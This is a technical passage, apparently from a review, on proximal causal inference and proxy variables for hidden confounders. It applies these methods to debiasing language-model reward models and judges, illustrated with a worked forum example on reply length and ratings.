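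The theorem therefore does not cover CARD's synthetic test, which used continuous variables and a binary S. CARD still did fairly well. The true and learned bias-free variables predicted each other with an average R² of 0.83, where 1 would be perfect.

Even perfect recovery would not give the causal effect of length. If length is the forum's surrogate, the bias-free set excludes length, so a reward model trained on this set would not reward length, just as Causal Reward Adjustment would not if it selected length. The model would also lose any aspect of quality that correlates with length.

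The second theorem uses rewards from several labellers instead of a surrogate. It assumes that each labeller's reward is a linear function of some of the hidden variables, plus noise. Recovering the bias-free set requires that every labeller's reward depend on every variable in the set, and that no spurious variable affect all the labellers' rewards. So if every labeller favours long replies, the method treats length as a genuine preference. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that nothing could distinguish such a spurious factor from a real one.

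All of the CARD experiments use a known surrogate. One experiment added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to training responses so that agreement with the user correlated with correctness, then varied this correlation in the test data. CARD's lowest accuracy was 63%, compared with 47% for an ordinary reward model and 49% for random scores. In another experiment, positive shoe reviews mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size, and the lowest accuracies were 60% for CARD and 31% for the ordinary model. A reward model trained on both sets of CARD's variables reached 55%, so leaving out the spurious set helped. These experiments show that CARD can reduce a bias the developer has already named, but they don't test whether it can find an unknown one.

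### Separating quality from what judges share

*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) looks for hidden factors in the scores that several model judges give to the same responses. It uses "confounder" for a hidden influence that several judges share, such as a preference for length, which need not be a common cause of a treatment and an outcome. The paper aims to combine the scores into a better estimate of quality without human labels.

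CARE splits the inverse of the judges' covariance matrix into S − L. The matrix S describes direct links between judges and should contain mostly zeros. L describes the influence of a few hidden factors, one of which is quality. The CARE-SVD version assumes that all variables are normally distributed, takes the factors from the eigenvectors of L, and treats the strongest factor as quality.

For this to recover the factors, they must be independent, differ in strength, and have orthogonal patterns of influence on the judges. Two patterns are orthogonal if multiplying them judge by judge and adding the products gives zero. If quality directly raises every judge's score, a bias can be orthogonal to it only if the bias raises some judges' scores and lowers others'. A preference for length that all the judges share would violate this condition, even though shared preferences are the reason for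 using CARE. Zhao and colleagues prove that small violations cause only small errors, but the violation from a shared preference could be large.

Choosing the strongest factor adds another assumption. If the judges agree more about length than about quality, CARE-SVD will label length as quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated examples to choose the factor when this is a concern.

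The other version, CARE-Tensor, treats quality and the confounder as binary in its basic form. It needs three groups of judges whose scores are independent across groups once quality and the confounder are fixed. The pattern of scores across the three groups then determines how common each combination of quality and confounder is, and what average scores it produces. A further step is needed to identify which combinations represent high quality, and by default it uses the leading eigenvector of L.

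The tests used 11 to 20 language models as judges on 12 public benchmarks. CARE-SVD had the lowest error on all six scoring tasks. The largest reported improvement was 26.8% over majority voting, on the UltraFeedback dataset, where the improvement over the best competing method was about 8%. One of CARE's two versions came first on five of the six classification and preference tasks. But the versions could differ greatly. On SHP, the Reddit preference dataset, CARE-Tensor had the highest accuracy of the nine methods (69.5%) and CARE-SVD the lowest (54.3%).

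Zhao and colleagues also compared the inferred confounders with measurable features of the text. One confounder had a correlation of 0.49 with length on a dataset of peer reviews, but the correlation was only 0.12 on PKU-Safer, a set of safety preferences. They don't claim that these correlations give a unique causal explanation of the confounders. The benchmark results don't give one either, because they measure agreement with human labels. If the labelers also favoured long answers, a method that used length as a measure of quality could still score well.

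## How two proxies can identify an effect

CARE-Tensor needs three independent groups of judges because it reconstructs the distribution of the hidden variables. An analyst who only wants the effect of one treatment can use two proxies without learning how accurate either is. The proxies must play different roles: one may be directly connected to the treatment but not the outcome, and the other to the outcome but not the treatment.

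Kuroki and Pearl showed in 2014 that an analyst can sometimes use two independent proxies to work out a proxy's error rates, then use those rates to correct the counts, as in the forum example with known error rates. Except in a special case with normal distributions, their proof required a proxy that did not itself affect the outcome. *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder* (Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2016) gave a formula that does not require the error rates and removes this restriction. *An Introduction to Proximal Causal Learning* (Tchetgen Tchetgen, Ying and colleagues, 2020) developed it into a general framework, usually called proximal causal inference. Its proxies are closely related to negative controls, which epidemiologists use to detect confounding.

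### What the proxies must satisfy

*Identifying Interventional Joint Distributions via Extended Bridge Functions* (Schott, 2026) illustrates the framework with a study of flu vaccination. People who pay attention to their health may be more likely to get vaccinated and less likely to be hospitalized with a respiratory infection, whether or not the vaccine works. Nobody recorded this health awareness (U), but the records contain the number of cancer screenings each person has had (Z) and their traumatic injuries (W). Both reflect health awareness, but cancer screenings don't prevent respiratory infections and flu vaccines don't prevent injuries.

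In general, Z is the treatment-side proxy and W the outcome-side proxy. The method requires four conditions:

1. Once the treatment and the confounder are fixed, Z is unrelated to the outcome.
2. Once the confounder is fixed, W is unrelated to the treatment and to Z.
3. Adjusting for U would give the right effect if U were recorded, which includes overlap at every level of U.
4. The proxies vary enough with U, a requirement called completeness.

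We cannot confirm the first two conditions from the records, because both concern what happens when U is fixed. Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues note that timing can help. A treatment cannot affect a variable recorded before it, so an early measurement is a natural candidate for W. Timing alone isn't enough, though, because an early measurement could still have influenced the treatment.

Completeness means that, for each treatment a, the only function v(U) satisfying E[v(U) | a, z] = 0 for every z is zero everywhere. If U has two values, this means that Z must be associated with U among treated cases and among untreated ones. When U, Z and W are all categorical, Z and W must each have at least as many categories as U.

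### Why the confounder drops out

The method looks for a bridge function h(a, w), which reproduces the average outcome at every value of Z:

E[Y | a, z] = E[h(a, W) | a, z]

With a two-valued W, the right side is h(a, 1) · P(W=1 | a, z) + h(a, 0) · P(W=0 | a, z). The analyst can estimate everything in the equation except h from the records, and then solve for h. The average of h over the whole population is the expected outcome under the intervention:

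E[Y | do(a)] = E[h(a, W)]

Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues call this the proximal g-formula. Shpitser, Wood-Doughty and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2021), in *The Proximal ID Algorithm*, give a short proof that uses each condition in turn. It begins by splitting both sides of the bridge equation by the value of U:

Σᵤ E[Y | a, u] · P(u | a, z) = Σᵤ E[h(a, W) | a, u] · P(u | a, z)

The first expectation doesn't mention z, because Z is unrelated to the outcome once a and u are fixed. The second doesn't mention z either, because W is unrelated to Z. Each side is therefore an average of some function of U, with the same weights P(u | a, z) on both sides. The difference between the two functions averages to zero for every z, so by completeness it is zero everywhere:

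E[Y | a, u] = E[h(a, W) | a, u]

An equation that the analyst solved with recorded variables thus also holds at every level of the unrecorded one. Since W is unrelated to the treatment once U is fixed, the right side equals E[h(a, W) | u]. Averaging both sides over P(u) gives

Σᵤ E[Y | a, u] · P(u) = E[h(a, W)]

The left side is the backdoor formula for U, so it equals E[Y | do(a)] by the third condition. The right side contains only the treatment and W. Several functions may solve the bridge equation, but they all give the same value of E[Y | do(a)].

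### The forum with two clusterings

Suppose the forum's developer has clustered the questions, and call this label Z. The developer also clusters each asker's earlier posts, which the writers never read, and calls that label W. Each label matches the asker's real type 80% of the time. Their errors are independent of each other, of the reply and of the rating. The 1,000 replies then look like this:

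| Reply | Z (question) | Number of replies | Share good | Share with W = depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Depth | 340 | 0.776 | 0.765 |
| Long | Quick answer | 160 | 0.600 | 0.500 |
| Short | Depth | 160 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Short | Quick answer | 340 | 0.324 | 0.235 |

Among long replies, the share of good ratings is 0.1765 higher in Z's depth cluster than in its quick-answer cluster. The share of askers whom W also places in its depth cluster is 0.2647 higher. Both differences arise because Z's depth cluster contains more real depth-seekers. Their ratio, 0.1765 / 0.2647 = 0.667, converts a difference in W into a difference in ratings. Short replies give the same ratio, and the bridge function is

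h(a, w) = 0.167 + 0.1·a + 0.667·w

Half of all askers have W = 1, so h averages 0.60 for long replies and 0.50 for short ones. The estimated effect is 0.10, which is correct.

Correcting the raw difference of 0.34 for bias gives the same result. W's depth cluster contains 68% of the askers who received long replies and 32% of those who received short ones. Multiplying this gap of 0.36 by 0.667 gives the entire bias, 0.24, and subtracting that from 0.34 leaves 0.10.

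The bridge function exaggerates the difference between W's clusters to correct for askers whom W puts in the wrong cluster, so its values are not predictions of ratings. For example, it equals 0.933 for a long reply to an asker in W's depth cluster, but only 77.6% of such replies get good ratings.

For linear models, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues recommend proximal two-stage least squares, which standard software can run. The analyst regresses W on the treatment and Z, then regresses the outcome on the treatment and the predicted values of W. In the forum this also gives 0.10. They warn that using W itself, or both W and Z, in the second regression instead of the predicted values generally leaves bias. Ordinary adjustment is also biased in the forum, giving 0.276 with W alone and 0.227 with both labels.

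### Too few categories

The rule about categories matters even when the proxies meet every other requirement. In the forum example with experts, students and beginners, the true effect of length is 0.10. Suppose Z and W each distinguish experts from everyone else with 80% accuracy, and their errors are independent. The proximal formula then gives 0.012, the same figure as ordinary adjustment for an error-free expert label. The formula corrects for the errors in both proxies, but neither proxy separates students from beginners.

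Miao and colleagues express the categorical case in matrix form. If Z and W have k categories each, then

P(y | do(a)) = P(y | Z, a) · P(W | Z, a)⁻¹ · P(W)

Here P(W | Z, a) is the k × k table that gives the distribution of W for each value of Z. An analyst can check from the records that this table has an inverse. The table for the forum with three kinds of asker has one, but the answer is still wrong because the check relies on U having no more than k categories, which the records don't establish.

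*Causal Inference Under Unmeasured Confounding With Negative Controls* (2021) shows that, in categorical and linear settings, completeness is sufficient but not necessary for bridge functions to exist. It gives a linear example in which one-dimensional proxies are enough to adjust for a two-dimensional confounder. This can happen when the parts of U that the proxies miss don't matter for the effect. A developer would need some reason to believe this condition holds. It fails in the three-type forum because students and beginners differ in both the replies they get and the ratings they give.

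In *Semiparametric proximal causal inference*, Cui, Pu and colleagues (2020) argue that completeness commonly holds for continuous variables. They cite a proof that any distribution satisfying completeness has distributions arbitrarily close to it that violate the condition, and they argue from plausibility because completeness is difficult to test. In *Partial Identification of Causal Effects Using Proxy Variables*, Ghassami, Zhang and colleagues (2023) consider completeness a strong condition that may severely limit the choice of proxies. The two views may differ less in practice, because a proxy that barely satisfies completeness is of little use in a finite sample.

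Miao and colleagues developed a test of whether the treatment has any effect, which can work even when the proxies have too few categories for a full estimate. Z can have fewer categories than U, as long as W has enough. Any two groups with the same distribution of W then have the same mixture of askers, so if length had no effect, they would also have the same ratings. In two rows of the forum table, half the askers have W = depth, but 60% of the long replies in one row and 50% of the short replies in the other have good ratings, so length must have some effect.

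### Proxies that share errors or break the other conditions

Now suppose that the developer uses the question clusters for both Z and W. The share with W = depth is then 1 in Z's depth cluster and 0 in the other, so the ratio is 0.1765 / 1. The bridge function becomes

h(a, w) = 0.324 + 0.276·a + 0.176·w

This is the share of good ratings for each reply length and cluster. Averaging it gives 0.276, the ordinary adjusted estimate from a single proxy. Cui and colleagues describe the same reduction for the case where Z = W and that variable captures all the confounding, so the reduction is harmless. The forum's clusters don't capture all of it, and the second copy does nothing to remove the rest.

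Partial copying also biases the estimate. If W repeats Z's label for one asker in ten and is independent for the rest, the estimate is 0.152. If W repeats it for half of the askers, the estimate is 0.240. Both labels are still 80% accurate in each case, so a developer who checked only accuracy would miss the problem. Two clusterings of the same hidden states could easily share this many errors.

The condition that W is unrelated to the treatment fails if the developer computes W from a thread that includes the reply. If a long reply makes W 15 percentage points more likely to be "depth", whatever the asker wanted, the estimate is 0.10 − 0.667 × 0.15 = 0. If instead the askers in Z's depth cluster rate replies 5 percentage points more generously for a reason unrelated to U, the estimate falls to 0.05. *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference* (2025) calls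 proximal identification "no panacea" for this reason, and recommends checking how sensitive the estimate is to such violations.

### The treatment bridge

Cui and colleagues found another way to use the same proxies. If U were recorded, an analyst could weight each long reply by 1 / P(A=1 | U), so that askers who rarely received one counted for more. Their treatment bridge q(z, a) replaces these unknown weights with a function of Z that satisfies

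E[q(Z, a) | a, w] = 1 / P(a | w)

for every w. The expected outcome under the intervention is then the average of q(Z, a) · Y, counting cases with any other treatment as zero. The proof resembles the one for h, with the proxies exchanging roles. Completeness now concerns how much W reveals about U, rather than how much Z does.

In the forum, q is 6.25 for a long reply in Z's quick-answer cluster and 0 for a long reply in its depth cluster. For short replies these weights are reversed. The method therefore uses only the table's two middle rows. Half the askers in each of those rows want depth, as in the forum as a whole, so their shares of good ratings, 0.60 and 0.50, are already the right ones. (The weights are this simple because the clusters are right as often as the writers match reply length to the asker. With other numbers all four rows would count.)

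An analyst can also combine the two bridges:

E[Y | do(a)] = E[h(a, W) + 1{A=a} · q(Z, a) · (Y − h(a, W))]

Here 1{A=a} is 1 for cases that received treatment a and 0 otherwise. The formula is doubly robust, meaning that it gives the right answer if either h or q is correct. Suppose the forum's analyst uses the correct q but mistakenly uses the ordinary cluster averages for h. The averages alone would give 0.276, but the second term corrects this to 0.10. If h is correct but the analyst mistakenly uses the ordinary weights 1 / P(a | z) for q, the second term averages to zero and the result is again 0.10. With both mistakes, the result is 0.23.

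Cui and colleagues tested this on simulated datasets of 2,000 cases, distorting W, Z or both before fitting the bridges. Each estimator that relied on one bridge had little bias when that bridge had the right form, even if the other bridge did not.

Double robustness protects against errors in fitting the bridges but not against bad proxies. If W depends on the reply or shares errors with Z, both bridge equations have the wrong solutions, and combining them doesn't help.

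### Why weak proxies make the answer unstable

Suppose the two clusterings are only 60% accurate but still have independent errors. With unlimited data, the method works as before. Among long replies, the share of good ratings now differs between Z's clusters by 0.052, and the share with W = depth differs by 0.026. The ratio is 2, and the estimate is 0.10. But both differences are small, so a slight error in either one greatly changes their ratio and therefore the estimate.

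The next table shows what happens if W's label changes from "quick answer" to "depth" for a few askers who received long replies and are in Z's quick-answer cluster. Everything else stays the same.

| Labels changed, out of 1,000 | Estimate with 80% proxies | Estimate with 60% proxies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.091 | 0.025 |
| 5 | 0.077 | −0.83 |

With five changes, the weaker proxies imply that −32% of long replies would get good ratings. Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues describe the general bridge equation as potentially ill-posed, meaning that tiny changes in the data can produce large changes in the solution. With continuous proxies, the analyst has to recover a function from its averages, and quite different functions can have nearly the same averages.

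With 1,000 replies and 80% proxies, the forum's 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.22. This is about as wide as the interval for an analyst who has one proxy and knows its error rates. With 60% proxies, the developer would need about 30 times as many replies for the same precision.

*Simultaneous Inference for Proximal Causal Learning with Weak Proxies* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures the proxies' strength by the smallest singular value of a matrix that relates Z to W within each treatment group. This value is the smallest factor by which the matrix scales the length of any vector. If it is near zero, very different bridge functions fit the data almost equally well. For the forum's long replies, the matrix can be the two-by-two table of how often each combination of Z and W occurs. Its smallest singular value is 0.050 with 80% proxies and 0.006 with 60% proxies.

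Their theory requires this strength to be large compared with 1/√n, where n is the number of records. The condition is about what happens as n grows, so it sets no exact cut-off, but it gives a rough sense of scale. For 1,000 replies, 1/√n is 0.032, which lies between the forum's two values.

The combined formula helps here because its bias depends on the product of the errors in h and q. Earlier analyses bounded the two errors separately and multiplied the bounds, which counted the weakness of the proxies twice. Wang and colleagues proved a tighter bound that counts it once. In one numerical example, the true bias was 11.0, the tighter bound was 21.0 and the older one was 571.8. An analyst relying on the older bound might reject proxies that are strong enough to use.

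They also add a penalty that keeps the bridges' coefficients small. Such penalties stabilise the estimate, but they can bring back confounding. If the forum's analyst penalised the slope on W until it fell from 0.667 to 0.333, the estimate would be 0.34 − 0.333 × 0.36 = 0.22. A slope of zero would give the raw difference, 0.34. An estimate from weak proxies may therefore be stable because the penalty has undone much of the adjustment.

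### Bounds when completeness fails

Even when the records don't determine the effect, they can rule out some values. Ghassami and colleagues derive bounds from a single proxy without assuming completeness. With W alone, they require W to be unrelated to the treatment once U is fixed. They also assume that some bridge function exists and is never negative, but the analyst doesn't have to find it. Then

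E[1{A=a} · Y] / max P(a | w) ≤ E[Y | do(a)] ≤ E[1{A=a} · Y] / min P(a | w)

where the maximum and minimum are over the values of w. The reason is that the middle quantity averages h over everyone, while E[1{A=a} · Y] averages the same h with each value multiplied by P(a | w). Since h is never negative, dividing by the largest or smallest of these multipliers gives a bound.

In the forum, 36% of all replies are long and have good ratings. W's depth cluster receives long replies 68% of the time, and its other cluster 32%. If everyone received a long reply, the share of good ratings would be at least 0.36 / 0.68 = 0.53. The formula's upper bound exceeds 1, so the analyst uses 0.86, which would be the share if everyone who got a short reply would have liked a long one. For short replies, the bounds are 0.28 and 0.59. The effect of length therefore lies between −0.06 and 0.58. Without any proxy,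 the range would be −0.33 to 0.67.

If the analyst also assumes that the bridge function never exceeds 1, the same argument applies to bad ratings. This narrows the range to between 0.02 and 0.51, so length must help. One imperfect proxy can be enough to establish the direction of the effect, even though ordinary adjustment for it would have left most of the bias. But the extra assumption holds only if W is at least 75% accurate, which the analyst can't check without knowing U.

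Ghassami and colleagues offer similar bounds based on Z, but these bounds fail in the forum example. The formula assumes that the people who received short replies would, on average, have rated long ones between 0.600 and 0.776, the shares in Z's two clusters. Doing the same for short replies puts the effect between 0.22 and 0.40, but the true effect is 0.10. The formula requires a treatment bridge that is never negative, but in the version these bounds use, the forum's bridge equals −1 for long replies in Z's depth cluster. Most people who received short replies wanted a quick answer, but among those who received long replies, the share who did was smaller in both of Z's clusters.

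Bounds need fewer assumptions than a single estimate, but a violated assumption can still make them exclude the true value. A developer who reports bounds should explain why a non-negative bridge is plausible, particularly for weak proxies, whose bridges tend to take extreme values. In the forum with 60% proxies, h ranges from −0.5 to 1.6.

Ghassami and colleagues note that one proxy can sometimes yield a single estimate under stronger assumptions. *Identifying Causal Effects Using a Single Proxy Variable* (2026) uses a noisy proxy that is unrelated to both the treatment and the outcome once the confounder is fixed.

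### Many candidates, some of them invalid

A developer can produce dozens of possible proxies from text and may suspect that some are invalid without knowing which. Rakshit, Shi and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2025) study this problem for linear models in *Adaptive Proximal Causal Inference with Some Invalid Proxies*. They begin with one valid W and several candidates for Z, some of which may affect the outcome directly. The analyst runs two regressions on the treatment and all the candidates, one for the outcome and one for W. For each candidate, the analyst then divides its coefficient in the outcome regression by its coefficient in the W regression.

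Every valid candidate gives the same ratio, which would be 0.667 in the forum. An invalid one usually gives a different ratio. If four candidates have ratios of 1, 1, 1 and 2, and the analyst knows that at least two are valid, the correct ratio must be 1. If the ratios are 1, 1, 2 and 2, the analyst can't tell from the data which pair is valid. When more than half the candidates are valid, the median ratio is correct. Rakshit and colleagues combine a median with the LASSO, a regression method that sets many small coefficients to exactly zero, to choose the valid candidates and estimate the effect. They then adjust for the invalid candidates as ordinary recorded variables. They also extend the method to cases with several candidates for W, some of which may be invalid.

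The method in *Fortified Proximal Causal Inference with Many Invalid Proxies* (Yu, Shi and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2025) requires the analyst to specify only that at least γ of the K candidates for Z are valid. It does not need a linear model or a majority of valid candidates. It uses functions of the treatment and the candidates that average to zero whichever K − γ candidates are held fixed. If the invalid candidates affect the outcome only by adding a term to it, that term cancels in any comparison based on these functions. A smaller γ weakens the assumption but leaves fewer functions to use, so it discards information.

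Yu and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis with several values of γ. The true value of the estimated quantity stays the same as long as γ doesn't exceed the number of valid candidates, so an estimate that shifts as γ increases suggests that γ is too large. A stable estimate is less informative, since all the candidates could be invalid in similar ways.

This is a particular worry with learned proxies. If twenty clusterings of the same hidden states all reflect how fluently the asker writes, and fluent askers rate more generously for reasons unrelated to U, the candidates could give the same wrong ratio. Both methods also need some candidates whose errors are independent of W's.

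### Neural estimators

Much of the recent work is about fitting the bridge functions when the proxies have many dimensions. *Proximal Causal Learning under Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) fits one neural network to h for treated cases and another for untreated ones. The errors Y − h have to average zero for each combination of treatment and Z, but h is not meant to predict individual outcomes, so training cannot simply minimise the squared errors. Instead, the method multiplies the errors of every pair of records and weights each product by how similar the two records are in treatment, Z and other recorded variables. The products tend to cancel if h is right, but if h is too low for a group of similar records, their errors have the same sign and the products add up to a large loss.

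The networks receive estimated proxies rather than recorded ones, so the four conditions apply to the estimates. Even if a method is designed to estimate two separate sources of information about U, the bridge equation will give the wrong h if the estimates of Z and W share errors.

Bozkurt, Galashov and colleagues (2026), in *Doubly Robust Proxy Causal Learning with Neural Mean Embeddings*, fit both bridges with neural networks and combine them. Their method, DR-PCL-Net, works with continuous treatments and complex ones such as images. Estimating a treatment bridge usually involves the probability of each treatment given W, which is very hard to estimate when the treatment is an image. They avoid estimating it by training on a loss with two terms. The first uses the treatment and W from the same record, and the second pairs the treatment from one record with W from another. Comparing the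 real pairs with the shuffled ones provides the information that the probabilities would have supplied.

They prove that the method's error depends on the smaller of the two bridge errors and on the error of a final regression. Each bridge error measures how far the fitted function is from satisfying its own equation, and it can be small even when the function is far from the true bridge. DR-PCL-Net outperformed competing methods in most of their tests, some of which used images as treatments.

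Despite this flexibility, the method requires overlap even when the treatment is an entire response. Where overlap fails, a neural network would have to extrapolate.

Cui and colleagues also point out that, with flexible models, the usual confidence intervals are valid only if the errors in both fitted bridges shrink faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the number of records. They doubt this is achievable in most practical settings where the recorded variables have many dimensions, and it is even harder when the bridge equations are ill-posed. They prefer simple formulas for h and q, with double robustness to protect the estimate if one of the formulas is wrong. A language model's hidden states have thousands of dimensions, so a developer would probably have to reduce them to a few variables before using them as proxies.

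## Building valid proxies from text and representations

A developer can avoid working with thousands of dimensions by asking a language model a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether its writer wants a detailed answer. Chen and colleagues build both proxies this way. They take two separate texts about each person, both written before the treatment, and label each with a different zero-shot classifier, a model that hasn't been trained on labelled examples of the task. One classifier's answers serve as Z and the other's as W, and the proximal g-formula then estimates the effect without needing the confounder's true value for anyone.

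In one example, researchers compare two kinds of drug for stroke patients. An irregular heart rhythm may influence both the doctor's choice of drug and the patient's recovery. If the hospital's tables don't record the irregular rhythm, a heart-scan report and a nurse's notes may each contain traces of it.

### Four pitfalls

The first pitfall is to use one classifier's answers in the backdoor formula as though they were the confounder, as the forum's developer did with a single label. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues do the same when they give a policy a noisy proxy as input and describe the result as backdoor adjustment.

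Using text from after the outcome breaks the proximal conditions. The path A → Y → text → W connects W to the treatment, and Y → text → Z connects Z to the outcome. As its paper describes it, CausalDPO makes both mistakes because it uses a single set of clusters computed from records that include the user's choice.

Chen and colleagues allow one of the two texts to come after the treatment or influence it, as long as the other does neither. Under the proximal conditions, the text that does either must supply Z, and the outcome must not have affected that text. On the forum, writers read the question before they choose a length, so a label computed from the question can serve only as Z, and W has to come from something the writers never saw.

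The third pitfall is to compute both proxies from the same text. The path Z ← text → W stays open when U is fixed, so an odd phrase can push both proxies in the same direction. The proxies have to come from two texts that are independent of each other once U and the recorded covariates are fixed.

The fourth pitfall, using the same classifier for both texts, is a problem only in practice. If the texts are independent given U, labels computed separately from each text are also independent given U, even if one model computes both. Chen and colleagues prove that such labels satisfy the conditions if U has two values and each label carries some information about it. They still recommend using two models because of their results with real notes.

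### Results with simulated and clinical text

In the first experiment, the true effect is 1.3, and each "text" is four random numbers that depend on U and a recorded covariate.

| Texts | Classifiers | Estimated effect | Bias | Odds ratio between Z and W (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | One | 1.304 | 0.004 | 1.35 to 1.42 |
| Separate | Two | 1.343 | 0.043 | 1.82 to 1.94 |
| Same | One | 1.430 | 0.130 | Effectively infinite |
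| Same | Two | 1.407 | 0.107 | 7.9 to 8.4 |

The confidence intervals for the effect contained 1.3 only when the proxies came from separate texts. According to the simulation's equations, adjusting for the recorded covariate but not U would leave a bias of about 0.16, so the proxies from a single text removed less than a third of that bias. One of the classifiers was trained on the true values of U, so this experiment tests the design rather than the ability of language models to label text.

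The second experiment used real notes and diagnoses from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records. Chen and colleagues hid one diagnosis, such as heart failure, and simulated a treatment and an outcome that depended on it. They then asked two language models, Flan-T5 XXL and OLMo-7B-Instruct, whether each patient was likely to have the condition. Using Flan's label alone in the backdoor formula gave a large bias in every case. Labeling both notes with Flan gave more bias than labeling one with Flan and the other with OLMo. Two combinations of diagnosis and notes passed the check on the proxies, and both gave estimates close to 1.3.

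Among patients with the same heart-failure status, Flan's labels for the two notes still had an odds ratio of about 2.1, where 1 would mean no association. When Flan labeled one note and OLMo the other, the odds ratio was about 1.2. Chen and colleagues suggest that Flan may give similar answers whatever the note contains, but that alone would not create an association, because a model that ignored the notes would give every patient the same label. The notes probably share other information that affects Flan's answers, and a second model helps if it responds to different information. In one combination that failed the check, Chen and colleagues found patients whose lung cancer influenced both notes.

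These experiments test whether two notes can provide independent labels. They don't test whether notes influence treatment or reflect its results, because the treatments and outcomes were simulated without using the notes.

### The odds-ratio check

The check uses the odds ratio between Z and W. On the forum, this is the odds that W is "depth" when Z is "depth", divided by the same odds when Z is "quick answer". If the labels carry no information about U, the odds ratio should be close to 1. If it is very high, the labels probably share information beyond U. Chen and colleagues accept the proxies if the whole 95% confidence interval lies above 1 and below a cutoff that the analyst chooses. They use 2 in their experiments.

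That cutoff would reject the forum's valid proxies. If Z and W are each 80% accurate and have independent errors, they agree for 680 of the 1,000 askers, 340 in each cluster, and disagree for 320. The odds ratio is (340 × 340) / (160 × 160), or about 4.5. The next table compares this pair with others, including pairs in which W repeats Z's label for one asker in ten.

| Accuracy of each label | Errors | Odds ratio | Estimated effect (truth 0.10) |
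|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Independent | 4.5 | 0.10 |
| 80% | W repeats Z for 10% of askers | 6.1 | 0.15 |
| 60% | Independent | 1.2 | 0.10 |
| 60% | W repeats Z for 10% of askers | 1.7 | 0.29 |

A cutoff of 2 rejects the first pair, which gives the right answer, and accepts the last, which leaves about four fifths of the bias. The cutoff therefore has to depend on how accurate the labels should be. If both labels have accuracy p and the two kinds of asker are equally common, valid proxies have an odds ratio of

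[(p² + (1 − p)²) / (2p(1 − p))]²

The odds ratio exceeds 2 once p is above about 71%. It also depends on how common the confounder is. If only 10% of askers wanted depth, two valid labels that are each 80% accurate would have an odds ratio of about 2.3.

The pairs that passed the check in the clinical experiment were weak proxies. For heart failure, OLMo's labels were right for 58.8% of patients, while answering "no" for everyone would have been right for 65.1%. A better pair might have failed the check because it was more accurate. Chen and colleagues tell analysts to use domain knowledge to set the cutoff and warn that a wrong cutoff can let biased estimates through.

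Even a suitable cutoff depends on knowing the labels' accuracy precisely. The odds ratio of 6.1 in the table could also come from two valid labels that are each 83% accurate. With a third label whose errors are independent, the developer could estimate the accuracy of all three, much as CARE-Tensor does with three groups of judges. This would require another suitable text. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) extends this kind of analysis to more than three imperfect labels.

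### Proximal balancing

Another approach is to check how the proxies relate to the treatment. In *Proximal Balancing for Causal Effect Estimation under Unmeasured Confounding*, Jung (2026) divides the proxies into blocks, holds one out, and learns a summary φ of the others and the recorded covariates X. The summary passes a balance check if, at each value of φ, the held-out block Wⱼ and X have the same distribution for treated and untreated cases. The analyst then adjusts for φ as an ordinary variable, without a bridge function.

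According to the main theorem, if the summary passes exactly and every value of φ includes both treated and untreated cases, then

effect = E[E(Y | A=1, φ) − E(Y | A=0, φ)]

This requires two assumptions about the hidden confounder:

1. Once U, the covariates and the kept blocks are fixed, the treatment is unrelated to the held-out block and to the outcomes each case would have with or without treatment.
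2. At each value of φ, if two mixtures of hidden circumstances would lead to different average outcomes, they also produce different distributions of Wⱼ and X.

Under the first assumption, the treatment can't change Wⱼ directly, so the distribution of Wⱼ in each treatment group reflects only that group's mix of hidden circumstances. If the distributions match, the second assumption implies the two groups would have the same average outcome under the same treatment. Any difference in their actual average outcomes is therefore due to the treatment. We can't confirm either assumption from the records, since both involve U.

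Suppose the developer in the forum example keeps Z and holds out W. In Z's depth cluster, W is "depth" for 76.5% of askers with long replies and 50% of those with short ones, so the check fails. This is the correct result, because adjusting for Z gives a wrong estimate, 0.276. For a very similar pair of noisy labels, Jung proves that no summary of one can balance the other, although the two-proxy formula works. In other cases a summary does balance the held-out proxy but the two-proxy formula fails, so neither method replaces the other.

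When balance is only approximate, Jung bounds the bias:

|bias| ≤ Γ · D / (η(1 − η))

D measures how much the held-out block Wⱼ and the covariates X improve predictions of the treatment once φ is known. It is the root-mean-square difference between the treatment probabilities predicted with and without Wⱼ and X. Both treatments must have a probability of at least η at every value of φ. Γ limits how far the average outcomes can differ for a given difference in the distribution of Wⱼ and X.

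For the forum, D is 0.123, η is 0.32 and Γ is 0.311. These give a bound of 0.176, which equals the bias that remains after adjusting for Z. But calculating Γ requires W's accuracy and the asker's influence on ratings, which the developer doesn't know. A small D alone doesn't guarantee a small bias, because Γ could be large.

Jung's algorithm, PROBE, handles cases where nobody knows which block is valid. It tries different ways of holding out blocks, discards those that fail the check, and returns the median of the largest group of similar estimates. In simulations with 24,000 records and a true effect of 1, its average error was about 0.02. Exact balance was possible in these simulations because the kept blocks recorded a separate cause of treatment as well as noisy measurements of U, which would not have been enough alone. A suitable mixture of the two can make their influences on treatment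 cancel.

Passing the check does not guarantee that a choice is valid. In the simulations, holding out one block passed in 396 of 400 datasets but gave an average estimate between 0.62 and 0.67, because the block violated the second assumption. PROBE's estimates were still good because the valid choices outnumbered this one. As with the methods that choose among many candidate proxies, invalid choices that agree with each other could determine the estimate instead.

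PROBE also did well on three benchmarks that combine real covariates with simulated proxies and treatments. In the original runs, a two-proxy method was more accurate on two of them when the proxies were assigned the correct roles, but did much worse on all three when the roles were swapped. PROBE is therefore most attractive when a developer can't tell which proxy has which role.

Jung also used chest X-rays as proxies for the severity of an illness and added marks to them that depended on the treatment. Excluding the marked region reduced the average error from 0.27 to 0.14 when only one region contained the mark, but exclusion raised the error from 0.39 to 0.44 when every region did. A language model's hidden states could resemble the second case if the text includes the reply, because traces of the treatment may be spread across all their coordinates. It would be safer to use separately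 encoded texts as the blocks.

### Past and present observations as proxies

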